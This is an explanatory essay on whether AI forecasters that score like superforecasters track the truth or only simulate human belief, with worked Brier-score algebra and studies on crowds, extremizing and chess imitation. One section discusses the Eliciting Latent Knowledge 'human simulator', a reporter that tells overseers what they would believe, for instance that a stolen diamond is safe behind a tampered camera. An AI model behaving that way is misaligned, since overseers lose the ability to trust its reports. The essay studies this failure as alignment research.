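# Why AI forecasts that match the best human forecasters may still only simulate human belief

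## What are the two hypotheses, and why do forecasts seem to test them?

AI forecasting means using AI systems to estimate the probabilities of future events. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Several organisations run tournaments in which these systems compete with each other and with people. One is Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and receive scores for them. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 automated forecasters, or bots, on 297 questions. A typical question asked whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would file the registration statement for a public share offering with the US securities regulator before March 15, 2026.

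Suppose a bot answers 20%. The bot may be a truth-tracker, a system whose forecast is its own best estimate of what will happen, given all it has read and can infer. In that case, 20% is its estimate of the chance that OpenAI will file by that date. The bot may instead be a human-belief simulator, a system whose forecast is its estimate of what some specified human or group of humans would say. In that case, 20% is its estimate of what a skilled forecaster who had read the same news would say. Either system could also write a page of sensible reasoning about share offerings before answering, since a skilled forecaster would write such a page too.

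The bots' instructions are consistent with both hypotheses. The bots that Metaculus itself entered shared a prompt that begins "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job", followed by the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of the news. That opening might lead a model to estimate carefully how likely the event is, or to imitate the forecaster described.

### How questions are written, resolved and scored

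A forecasting question must be precise enough that two strangers would later agree on the answer, so its writer names an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing test with two kinds of question. Market questions come from sites where people already forecast. One asks whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. A program writes the dataset questions by filling in a template from a public data series. One asks whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on some later date than on the day the forecast is due. When the date arrives, the organisers look up the answer and record a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it did not. Forecasters call this resolving the question.

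The standard score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, averaged over all questions:

(f − o)²

Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if OpenAI does not file in time and (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Anyone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, the usual baseline for having no information.

The squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast of f scores on average

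p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The part p(1 − p) comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it for a given p. The part (f − p)² is the penalty for an inaccurate forecast, and it is zero only when f equals p. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 30% scores 0.17. Karger and colleagues call such a score "strictly proper", which means forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe. The score is calculated only from the forecast and the outcome, so it doesn't measure how anyone arrived at the forecast.

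Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. If a fifth of all questions resolve as yes, someone who answers 20% to every one has perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who can sort the same questions into a half with a 5% chance and a half with a 35% chance is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, about 0.14, because the Brier score also rewards the sorting.

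### Superforecasters, crowds and prices

A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts have been among the most accurate in large, scored tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen about as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI systems have now come close to this group. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant gap between the best bots and Metaculus's professional forecasters.

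Pooling people's forecasts usually improves them. A crowd forecast is the median or mean of many people's forecasts, or the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 20 cents implies a chance of roughly 20%. To get human forecasts for ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public and took each group's median forecast on each question. The superforecasters' median scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121.

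### The direct translator and the human simulator

AI safety researchers already have names for a very similar pair of possibilities. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The designers train the reporter on easy cases, where people can watch the video and be confident of the answer. They hope it will also answer truthfully in hard cases, such as when someone has tampered with the camera so that the video looks normal, but the predictor's calculations reflect the tampering.

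Two quite different reporters fit this training equally well because they give the same answers on the easy cases. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms, which the report describes as what the human should believe. The human simulator uses the video and the actions to work out what a person would believe, and gives that as its answer. If the people who label the cases ever make a mistake, training even favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator answers that the diamond is there in both worlds, while the direct translator gives that answer only where the diamond is safe.

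In forecasting, as in the vault example, two procedures can give the same answers on every scored case, and then nobody can tell them apart by their scores. But a human judge supplies the label in the vault, while a forecast is scored against what happens. OpenAI either files or does not, so an error that the simulator copies from its humans now makes its score worse. Christiano and colleagues write that a ground-truth label would favor the direct translator, but they did not think better labels would be enough in the worst case. Even when they let the person who planned the tampering write the labels, they could describe a bad reporter that reasons within human concepts more thoroughly than any real observer, and so matches the direct translator throughout training. The forecasting counterpart would be a system that simulates a better forecaster than any who exists.

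Outcomes are also a noisy test of forecasts. The diamond is either in the room or not, but a forecast of 20% isn't wrong just because the event happens. If the true chance is 20%, and the truth-tracker answers 20% while the simulated expert answers 25%, the formula above gives the truth-tracker an average advantage of 0.05², or 0.0025 per question. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.04. It therefore takes about a thousand independent questions of this kind before the advantage is twice its standard error, and Metaculus's spring tournament compared bots with professionals on 99 questions.

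Human opinion sometimes serves as the label. Many market questions on ForecastBench stay open for years. Until one resolves, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast, reasoning that crowds tend to get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches. This is a reasonable stopgap for ranking forecasters, but it makes it harder to test whether a system does more than agree with people, because forecasts score well during that time by matching the crowd.

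Another difference is that the predictor in the vault story must in some sense contain the fact of the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. A language model that simulates a human forecaster may contain no unreported estimate that is better than the human's answer.

### Why events after a training cutoff look like a clean test

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Questions about events before that date make a poor test because information about the outcome can leak to the model through its training data, which *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) calls "temporal contamination", or through search results. That paper compared seven modern models with readers that could not have known the outcomes. Six of the seven models scored higher than one such reader, which the paper attributes to memory of what had happened. *WorldReasoner* (2026) similarly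 reports that models with recent cutoffs can look artificially strong on a forecasting benchmark because many of the questions were already under way during their training.

Choosing events after the cutoff removes most of this problem, but a stated cutoff is only an estimate, and Karger and colleagues point out that later rounds of training may add newer knowledge. They therefore ask only about things that have no known answer on the day the forecast is due. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise rates fresh and still-open questions above attempts to detect memorisation after the fact. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, the benchmark behind its tournaments, it also reasoned that nobody can contaminate a test whose answers do not exist yet.

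When a bot gave its 20% forecast, no text recorded whether OpenAI had filed by March 15, so the bot could not have memorised the outcome or repeated it from a human. Accurate forecasts on hundreds of such questions therefore seem to show that the system is a truth-tracker, working out for itself what will happen. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, takes a view of this kind in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He writes that forecasting agents are "no longer just roleplaying" and can reason through questions like a skilled human. He relies partly on other evidence, such as models that solve open problems in mathematics, and he may well be right, but the tournament results alone do not establish his view.

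However, people publish what they expect long before a question's deadline, while the outcome is still unwritten, and they have published forecasts on thousands of similar questions in the past. Skilled human opinion is itself strong evidence about the outcome. In the ForecastBench comparison, a system that only reproduced the superforecasters' median would have scored 0.096, against 0.122 for the best language model and 0.25 for a constant 50%. Some of the 0.096 comes from open market questions, where the crowd forecast stood in for the outcome. But the superforecasters' median still scored 0.118 on dataset questions, which the data alone decide. A system could have matched that score by copying the median, without its own opinion about Abbeville's weather.

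Karger and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a model the human crowd's forecast. With the same style of prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 0.136 without the crowd forecast and 0.122 with it. All of the gain came from market questions, where the score improved from 0.133 to 0.107. The score on dataset questions stayed at 0.138. Part of the gain is probably automatic, again because the open questions were scored against the crowd forecast.

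Metaculus sensibly hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots so that they could not copy them, but a system could still estimate those forecasts if its training has taught it how skilled forecasters respond to news. Accuracy on open questions does not settle whether present systems do this.

### Why the difference matters

Training on human text may teach a model what is true, or only what people believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that if every answer in the training set is correct, an AI earns the same reward for telling the truth as for telling the questioner what he thinks is true, so training does not favor either. Forecasts seem to test which one the model has learned, because the outcome does not depend on what the questioner thinks. But they can only do this on questions where the truth differs from skilled opinion. A model that simulates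 human belief well might be a good adviser for everyday use, but it would misjudge the same events that skilled people misjudge, and with the same confidence.

"Beyond human belief" also needs a named human standard. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares AI forecasts of political events with the Metaculus community's forecasts and, for six of the events, with both the experts' median forecast and that median corrected for the experts' pessimism. An AI system could beat the uncorrected median just by having learned that experts are too pessimistic, which is knowledge about human belief. The corrected median is harder to beat. It is an example of a recalibrated crowd forecast, which uses past outcomes to adjust for the crowd's regular over- or underconfidence. It also matters whether the standard is one person or a group. A reader of the Forecasting Research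 Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters was unfair, since such a median is typically more accurate than any particular member. For the same reason, a system could outscore most individual superforecasters and still add nothing to their median.

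## How can predicting human opinion produce expert-level accuracy?

A system that predicts skilled forecasters closely will score nearly as well as they do, because its forecasts land near theirs and theirs are usually good. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Skilled human forecasts are accurate on the questions that tournaments score.
2. A model can predict those forecasts with small errors, even on questions it has never seen.
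3. The model's errors about the humans are unrelated to the humans' errors about the world.
4. If all of this holds, the model's Brier score is only slightly worse than the humans' score.
5. A truth-tracker could earn the same score.

Therefore, an expert-level Brier score does not reveal whether a system is a truth-tracker or a human-belief simulator.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical, so evidence could overturn them. Step 4 is algebra, and step 5 holds because the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. The conclusion is about what a score can show. It gives no reason to think that present systems are simulators. Showing that would require evidence about the systems themselves.

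### What an imitation error costs

Let h be the human forecast, q the model's imitation of it, and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The distance from the imitation to the outcome is the sum of two gaps:

q − y = (q − h) + (h − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all questions, with E standing for the average, gives

E(q − y)² = E(h − y)² + E(q − h)² + 2E[(q − h)(h − y)]

The left side is the imitator's Brier score, and E(h − y)² is the humans' Brier score. E(q − h)² is the mean squared imitation error, which measures how far the imitator's forecasts are from the humans' and does not involve the outcomes. The last term is positive if the imitator tends to go even higher than people on questions where they were already too high, and even lower where they were too low. It is negative if the imitator's departures from the human forecasts tend to be back toward the outcome.

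Suppose a skilled forecaster gives OpenAI's filing a 20% chance and the imitator answers 25%. Each is scored by squared error, so lower is better. If OpenAI does not file, the imitator scores 0.0625 and the forecaster 0.04, so the imitator does worse by 0.0225. If OpenAI files, the imitator scores 0.5625 and the forecaster 0.64, so the imitator does better by 0.0775. If the true chance is 20%, the imitator does worse on average by only 0.8 × 0.0225 − 0.2 × 0.0775 = 0.0025, which is the square of the 0.05 gap between the two forecasts.

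Over many questions, the last term vanishes if imitation errors are uncorrelated with human errors and at least one of the two averages zero. Imitation then adds only its own mean squared error to the score, and squaring makes small errors much smaller. In figures the Forecasting Research Institute published in October 2025, the superforecasters' median scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, and GPT-4.5, the best language model in the comparison, scored 0.101. The table starts from the superforecasters' score and adds imitation errors of various sizes. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so 0.05 means that the imitation typically misses the human forecast by five percentage points. The last column gives the share of the distance from 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, to a perfect 0 that each score covers.

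| Typical imitation error | Added to the score | Imitator's Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0835 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 64% |
| about 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.101 | 60% |

A typical imitation error of about 14 percentage points would account for the whole gap between GPT-4.5, the best language model, and the superforecasters. An imitator would have an error of that size if it matched the superforecasters exactly on half the questions and differed from them by 20 points on the other half. A fairly crude imitator could therefore have earned GPT-4.5's score.

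These numbers are only an illustration. The identity does not strictly apply to them, because the Institute adjusts its scores for question difficulty, and GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. Without shared questions, we also cannot measure how far apart their forecasts were.

The last term may not be zero, because an imitator could easily exaggerate human mistakes. But much of the human error h − y is luck, which can't be systematically related to anything an imitator writes beforehand, so only the gap between the human forecast and the true chance can contribute to the term. If superforecasters are typically 10 points away from the true chance and the imitator is typically 5 points away from the superforecasters, the last term is at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01. Even an imitator that exaggerated every human mistake in proportion would score 0.0935 in the example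 above, still better than GPT-4.5's 0.101.

### How a model could predict forecasts of new events

The imitator has to predict what people would say about events that came after its training, and it could do this partly by learning from old forecasts. Forecasting sites often show people's probabilities next to comments that explain them, and a model that has read these can learn which considerations change people's forecasts and by how much. Sometimes it can also find a human forecast for the question it has been asked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts may reach a model through its training data or its search results, which would make comparing the model with those humans circular.

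Even without such a forecast, a skilled person's answer is fairly predictable. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and a model can look it up or remember it. They then adjust for the news, where journalists and analysts usually publish their own expectations along with the facts. On the OpenAI question, a simulator might start from the low chances people generally gave to companies filing within a few weeks, then raise the number a little because the news summary mentions preparations. It could reach 20% by predicting what a forecaster would do at each step.

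Models can also learn general habits, such as giving extra weight to the status quo. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from a prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees traded. The model tended to rate events as unlikely, whatever they were. Most events in the market did not happen, so this habit improved its ordinary Brier score without showing any ability to tell one event from another. The study therefore added a second score that gives equal weight to events that happened and events that did not. PaLM 2 is an old model and forecast poorly overall, but a tendency to expect no change is easy to learn and brings any model that imitates people closer to cautious human forecasters.

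An early experiment suggests that a language model can produce human-like expectations without being asked to imitate people. In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) gave a model Wall Street Journal articles from 1984 to 2021 and asked for its expectations about the economy and financial markets. The answers closely matched surveys of professional forecasters, investors and chief financial officers. They also matched many of the ways those people depart from what economists call rational expectations, including under-reacting to news. The match suggests simulation but doesn't prove it, because a model could under-react for other reasons and its training text may have included reports of the surveys.

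### How well models predict people's judgments

The most detailed recent test uses answers that no model could have read. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to answer as the chief financial officer of a given company on a given date. They compared its answers with 6,075 responses, collected from 2002 to 2025, to a survey that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve Banks. For the main question, officers rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The model received a profile of the company and any earlier answers from the same person, and it could search the web for material from before the survey date. The test measured how closely the model matched the officer's answer, regardless of how the economy later performed.

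The model's answers accounted for 27% of the variation in the officers' answers. The share was 10% for officers with no earlier answers on record, 33% for those with one to three, and 49% for those with more than three. The survey's individual answers are not public, and Duke's contract with OpenAI excludes them from training. The model may well have been trained on the survey's public quarterly reports, but it could also distinguish between officers in the same quarter, and information about the average mood would not help with that.

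The model's predictions still had a typical error of about 15 points, even after the best straight-line correction, because officers' answers have a standard deviation of 17.6 points and the model explained only 27% of the variation. That error is much larger than the 5 or 10 points in the worked example. But an individual's answer is harder to predict than a group's median, because personal quirks partly cancel out in a group. When Graham and colleagues averaged the answers within each quarter, the model's average remained a significant predictor of the officers' average. A consumer sentiment index and professional growth forecasts added nothing significant once the model's average was included.

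For the survey's early 2020 quarter, the researchers told the model to use no information from after February 14. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, must have been trained on a great deal of text about the pandemic, yet its answers showed no drop in optimism, and neither did the officers' answers. The model apparently answered as a person unaware of what was coming would have, even though it could have given a more accurate answer. A single quarter is weak evidence, but this result is what one would expect from a capable simulator of human belief.

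Professional economic forecasts are closer to tournament forecasts. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the backgrounds of real economists on a long-running US survey panel. It also gave the model the economic data available at each date and the panel's previous median forecast. From 1999 to 2023, the simulated medians followed the human medians closely, particularly for unemployment and economic growth. For consumer price inflation, the two medians differed by 0.3 percentage points one quarter ahead and by 0.01 points four quarters ahead.

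Much of the accuracy depended on the inputs. When Hansen and colleagues removed the economists' backgrounds, the current data and the medians of previous human forecasts, the average error for economic growth rose by 53% at four quarters ahead and more than sevenfold for the current quarter. Hindsight may also have improved the forecasts, because the model's training text covered the years when US interest rates were near zero. In those years, the economists repeatedly predicted a rise, while the simulated panel correctly predicted that rates would stay low until 2015. The researchers found that the model was bad at reciting past economic figures, but a model that can't reproduce the figures may still have learned that rates stayed near zero for a long time.

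Researchers have used opinion surveys to test whether such prediction carries over to new questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that further training on survey results made models markedly better at predicting how groups of people answer, including groups and topics absent from the extra training. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) also found improvement on new countries and questions, but the models still made systematic errors on the new questions and gave less varied answers than people did. This lack of variety matters less when a model imitates a crowd's median than when it imitates each member of the crowd.

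Some of this success may come from a simple shortcut, which is to predict the answer to one question from the answer to a similar one. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, hid some of the answers people gave in two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles and asked three language models to fill them in. They compared the models with a baseline that filled in each missing answer using the known answer to the question closest in meaning. The models usually did better, but they got worse as the researchers showed them fewer answers, and in one survey their advantage over the baseline disappeared.

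None of these experiments measured how closely a model can predict superforecasters' probabilities for new events, so the 5 and 10 points in the worked example remain assumptions. There is also evidence that some forecasting systems do not closely imitate the market price, a well-known human standard. A model that nearly copied the market would make large errors on the same questions as the market. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared the size of several models' errors with the size of the market's and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41. Those models evidently did not simulate the market closely, although they might have been simulating a different or less accurate group of people.

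### Does predicting an expert require tracking the truth?

A critic could object that the two hypotheses hardly differ. To predict what a superforecaster will say about OpenAI's filing, a model has to account for how long such filings take to prepare, pick out the reports that matter and combine them sensibly. A superforecaster reasons about the world in the same way, so a model that does this well must be tracking the truth too.

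An experiment on people supports much of this objection. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group of 423 could win prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes. Another 428 competed to come closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters. The remaining 433 knew that nobody would score them.

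People who tried to predict the superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people who tried to predict the outcomes. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.52 for the first group, −0.53 for the second and −0.34 for people without a score. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the first group did somewhat worse than the second, at −0.51 against −0.61. Neither group came near the superforecasters' own −0.87 on the main measure, so the people predicting superforecasters did not imitate them closely.

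The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources. It suggests that participants may have assumed that superforecasters are usually close to the truth. If so, the best way to match the superforecasters was to research the question itself.

*Reciprocal Scoring* models a case in which predicting other forecasters and predicting the truth produce the same forecast. Each forecaster receives one noisy but unbiased piece of information about the answer, so her best prediction of the others' average equals her best estimate of the truth. Under these conditions, the critic is right that someone who tries only to predict the experts will also forecast the outcome.

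Predicting people does not always take so much reasoning about the world, though. In a further test by Graham and colleagues, company profiles and web searches together explained only about 10% of the variation in officers' answers, while the officers' own past answers alone explained 31%. Past answers were more predictive partly because people use a 0 to 100 optimism scale differently, but a superforecasting panel's median probably depends less on such habits.

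The more important limit on the objection is that human forecasts contain errors as well as knowledge. Hansen and colleagues describe a human forecast as an accurate signal about the world plus an error, part of which depends on the forecaster's background. A simulator may need knowledge of the world to recover the signal, but to match the human it must then add the expected error back.

Karger and colleagues describe two problems with asking forecasters to predict each other's answers. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics has a reason to copy their optimism against her own judgment. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language the others do not know has a reason to ignore it, since it will not affect their answers. The researchers recommend large teams of people with strong records to reduce both problems. If each person has an independent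 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. A language model may have been trained on far more text than any such team has read, so it would have to ignore more information to simulate the team faithfully.

The difference can be written exactly. Let s be everything the system has read and can infer. A truth-tracker answers E(y | s), the chance of the event given that information. A human-belief simulator answers E(h | s), the human forecast it expects given the same information. The simulator's answer differs from the truth-tracker's by

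E(h | s) − E(y | s) = E(h − y | s)

The right side is the part of the human error that the system could have predicted. Where that part is zero, the simulator and the truth-tracker give the same answer, so they are equally accurate. Everywhere else, the simulator repeats the human error, however much information it has about the world.

Suppose the untranslated article raises the chance of OpenAI's filing from 20% to 60%, and the superforecasters have not seen it. A truth-tracker given the article forecasts 60%, for an expected Brier score of 0.24. A perfect simulator of the superforecasters, given the same article, still forecasts their 20%, for an expected score of 0.40.

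## Can an imitator of human forecasters outperform them?

An imitator of human forecasters may copy their mistakes, but it can still outperform them in several ways, some of which need no extra knowledge of the world. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives the usual view in machine learning, that an imitator is not in general meant to outperform its expert. Because an imitator sometimes can, a system that scores better than skilled humans could still be simulating them.

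### Why an average beats its members

Suppose several people forecast the same event. Let fᵢ be one person's forecast, m the mean of all the forecasts, and y again the outcome. Each person's error is the sum of two gaps:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the people. The cross term is 2(m − y) times the average of fᵢ − m, and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging gives

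(m − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast therefore equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Variance is never negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never higher than the individuals' average, and it is lower whenever they disagree. The result doesn't require the forecasters to be unbiased or independent. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) apply this identity to groups of AI models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, and credit it to Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, who published it in 1994.

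Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that OpenAI will file and another gives 30%. If OpenAI does not file, they score 0.01 and 0.09, an average of 0.05, while their mean forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If it files, their average score is 0.65 and the mean forecast scores 0.64. Either way, the mean forecast improves on their average score by 0.01, which is the variance of the two forecasts. It doesn't necessarily beat the better of the two people, since the one who said 10% scores better than the mean forecast if OpenAI does not file.

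An imitator can benefit from the same effect. If experts share one underlying judgment about each question, but their stated forecasts depart from it by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the noise adds 0.10² = 0.01 to each expert's expected Brier score. Averaging ten experts cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth, so it adds only 0.001 to the expected score of their mean forecast. A simulator that predicts the shared judgment exactly will therefore have an expected score 0.01 better than each expert's and 0.001 better than the mean's, even though it has no information about OpenAI that the experts lack.

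The simulator can make some mistakes and still outperform each expert. If it typically misses the shared judgment by five percentage points, and its misses are random too, its lead over each expert falls by 0.0025, to 0.0075, and it now trails the mean of ten experts by 0.0015.

A system can arrive at the shared judgment without deliberately aiming for it. If it is trained to minimize the squared distance between its forecasts and individual experts' forecasts, its best answer is the average of what they might say, because it can't predict the noise in each forecast.

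### Chess models that beat their teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect in chess by training small language models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The three models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They received the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

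A model of this kind gives a probability to every possible next move. Zhang and colleagues analysed an idealised case, with unlimited data and every player equally represented, in which those probabilities are the average of the players' own. Picking each move at random according to these probabilities is like letting a randomly chosen player make it. They prove that a model that picks moves this way cannot do better than the best of its players.

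Lowering the model's temperature changes the result. This setting controls how strongly the model favours the moves it rates most likely, and near zero it almost always plays the top one. This acts as a majority vote. Weak players often find a reasonable move, and their blunders tend to differ, so a reasonable move wins the vote. With the temperature near zero, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings close to 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%, with much of the gain coming from large improvements in a small number of positions.

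The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Voting removes errors only if the voters make different ones, and the researchers suspected that stronger players' moves were too alike. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. That fits their explanation, although three data sets are too few to establish it. They also point out that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

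The chess result carries over to forecasting with one change. A language model that draws a single number from the range of forecasts people might give will, on average, score only as well as a typical individual. It gets the crowd's better score if its builders average many draws or if it reports the middle of the range. The condition on diversity also applies, because superforecasters who have all read the same news summary may share their mistakes, and averaging then removes less of the error.

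Several of the same researchers returned to the question in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made different errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

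Experts often share misconceptions outside their own fields, which can make a majority vote fail. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could still do well if experts wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough such experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. An imitator might therefore answer a question about bananas as a plant pathologist would and a question about share offerings as a securities lawyer would, and beat both of them across a whole tournament. The economist Tom Cunningham had earlier described this way of outperforming humans in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), where he warned that such a model will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Imitation makes forecasts worse on subjects where the least accurate people write the most.

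Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required combining facts from two experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. In forecasting, a model might combine a lawyer's knowledge of filing deadlines with a reporter's knowledge of OpenAI's accounts to make a forecast that neither would have made. Someone could still describe this as simulating a person who had talked to both, though such a person may not exist.

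Cunningham distinguishes four ways for a machine to be superhuman. Its errors can be smaller than those of the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best person, or whoever does best on each question. He thinks imitation can easily achieve the first three by reducing noise and combining expertise. The fourth is too strict a standard for uncertain events, because in a crowd of hundreds, somebody will have given an unlikely event a 95% chance just before it happened, often only by luck.

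### Why crowd forecasts are often too timid

Combining forecasts can affect bias and information as well as reduce noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates these three effects. Average forecasts are often systematically too close to 50%, and anyone who knows this can correct them.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute part of the bias to the ends of the probability scale. If the right forecast is 90%, a person can err upward by at most 10 points but downward by as much as 90, so random errors pull the mean toward the middle. These errors have little effect on the median, since as many people err upward as downward.

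The rest of the bias comes from people's sensible caution about what they don't know. Suppose five people start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 60%. Each is right to say 60%, so their average is 60%. But 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and combining the five pieces of evidence multiplies the odds to about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) make the general point that a weighted average does not behave as if it collects the forecasters' information. Satopää (2014) notes that the improved forecast may even lie outside the range of the individual forecasts, as 88% does here.

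To correct the bias, Baron and colleagues replace the average forecast p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power a. When a is greater than 1, forecasters call this extremizing, because it pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1. With a = 2.5, a crowd forecast of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes about 3% (odds of 1 to 32).

Baron and colleagues tested the correction on 80 questions from a forecasting study with more than 2,000 participants. Among people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best value of a for the mean forecast was 2.43, which improved the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. Less expert people needed a stronger correction, with a = 3.08, which improved their score from 0.196 to 0.139. Median forecasts also improved, though less, which supports the explanation that people keep their forecasts moderate because they know they lack information.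 The researchers chose a using the same 80 questions on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement on new questions would probably be somewhat smaller.

No single correction suits every crowd. If the five people had all read the same article, 60% might be the right answer and 88% a bad mistake. Baron and colleagues mention later cases where the best a was below 1, apparently because the forecasts were already much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when an average should become less extreme. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that being free to choose a gives the analyst room to fit the data. A fair correction therefore learns a from a crowd's past questions and applies it unchanged to new ones.

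An AI system can easily learn such a correction. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of bot tournaments, lists calibration after the fact among the adjustments worth making. A system that estimates the crowd's forecast and then corrects it no longer reports what any human would say, so strictly speaking it does more than simulate. But all its information about OpenAI's filing still comes from its estimate of human opinion.

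### The most that an imitator of the crowd can achieve

There is a limit to what such corrections can do. Let h be the crowd forecast and let r(h) be the probability of the outcome given that forecast. If events happen 10% of the time when the crowd says 20%, then r(0.20) = 0.10. Now consider a system that knows the crowd forecast and turns it into its own forecast by some rule g. With E again standing for the average over all questions, its Brier score is

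E(g(h) − y)² = E(r(h) − y)² + E(g(h) − r(h))²

To see why, write g(h) − y as (g(h) − r(h)) + (r(h) − y) and square it. Among questions with the same crowd forecast, the first part is constant and the second averages zero, so the cross term is zero on average. The last term in the formula can't be negative and is zero only when g(h) equals r(h), so no rule based on the crowd forecast alone can beat perfect recalibration.

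If the crowd gives 20% to each question in a group and a tenth of them resolve as yes, the crowd scores 0.10 and the recalibrated forecast of 10% scores 0.09. If half of these events really had a 2% chance and half an 18% chance, a truth-tracker that could tell the two halves apart would score about 0.084. The imitator can't reach that score even if it knows the crowd forecast exactly, because the crowd couldn't tell the halves apart and gave both the same forecast.

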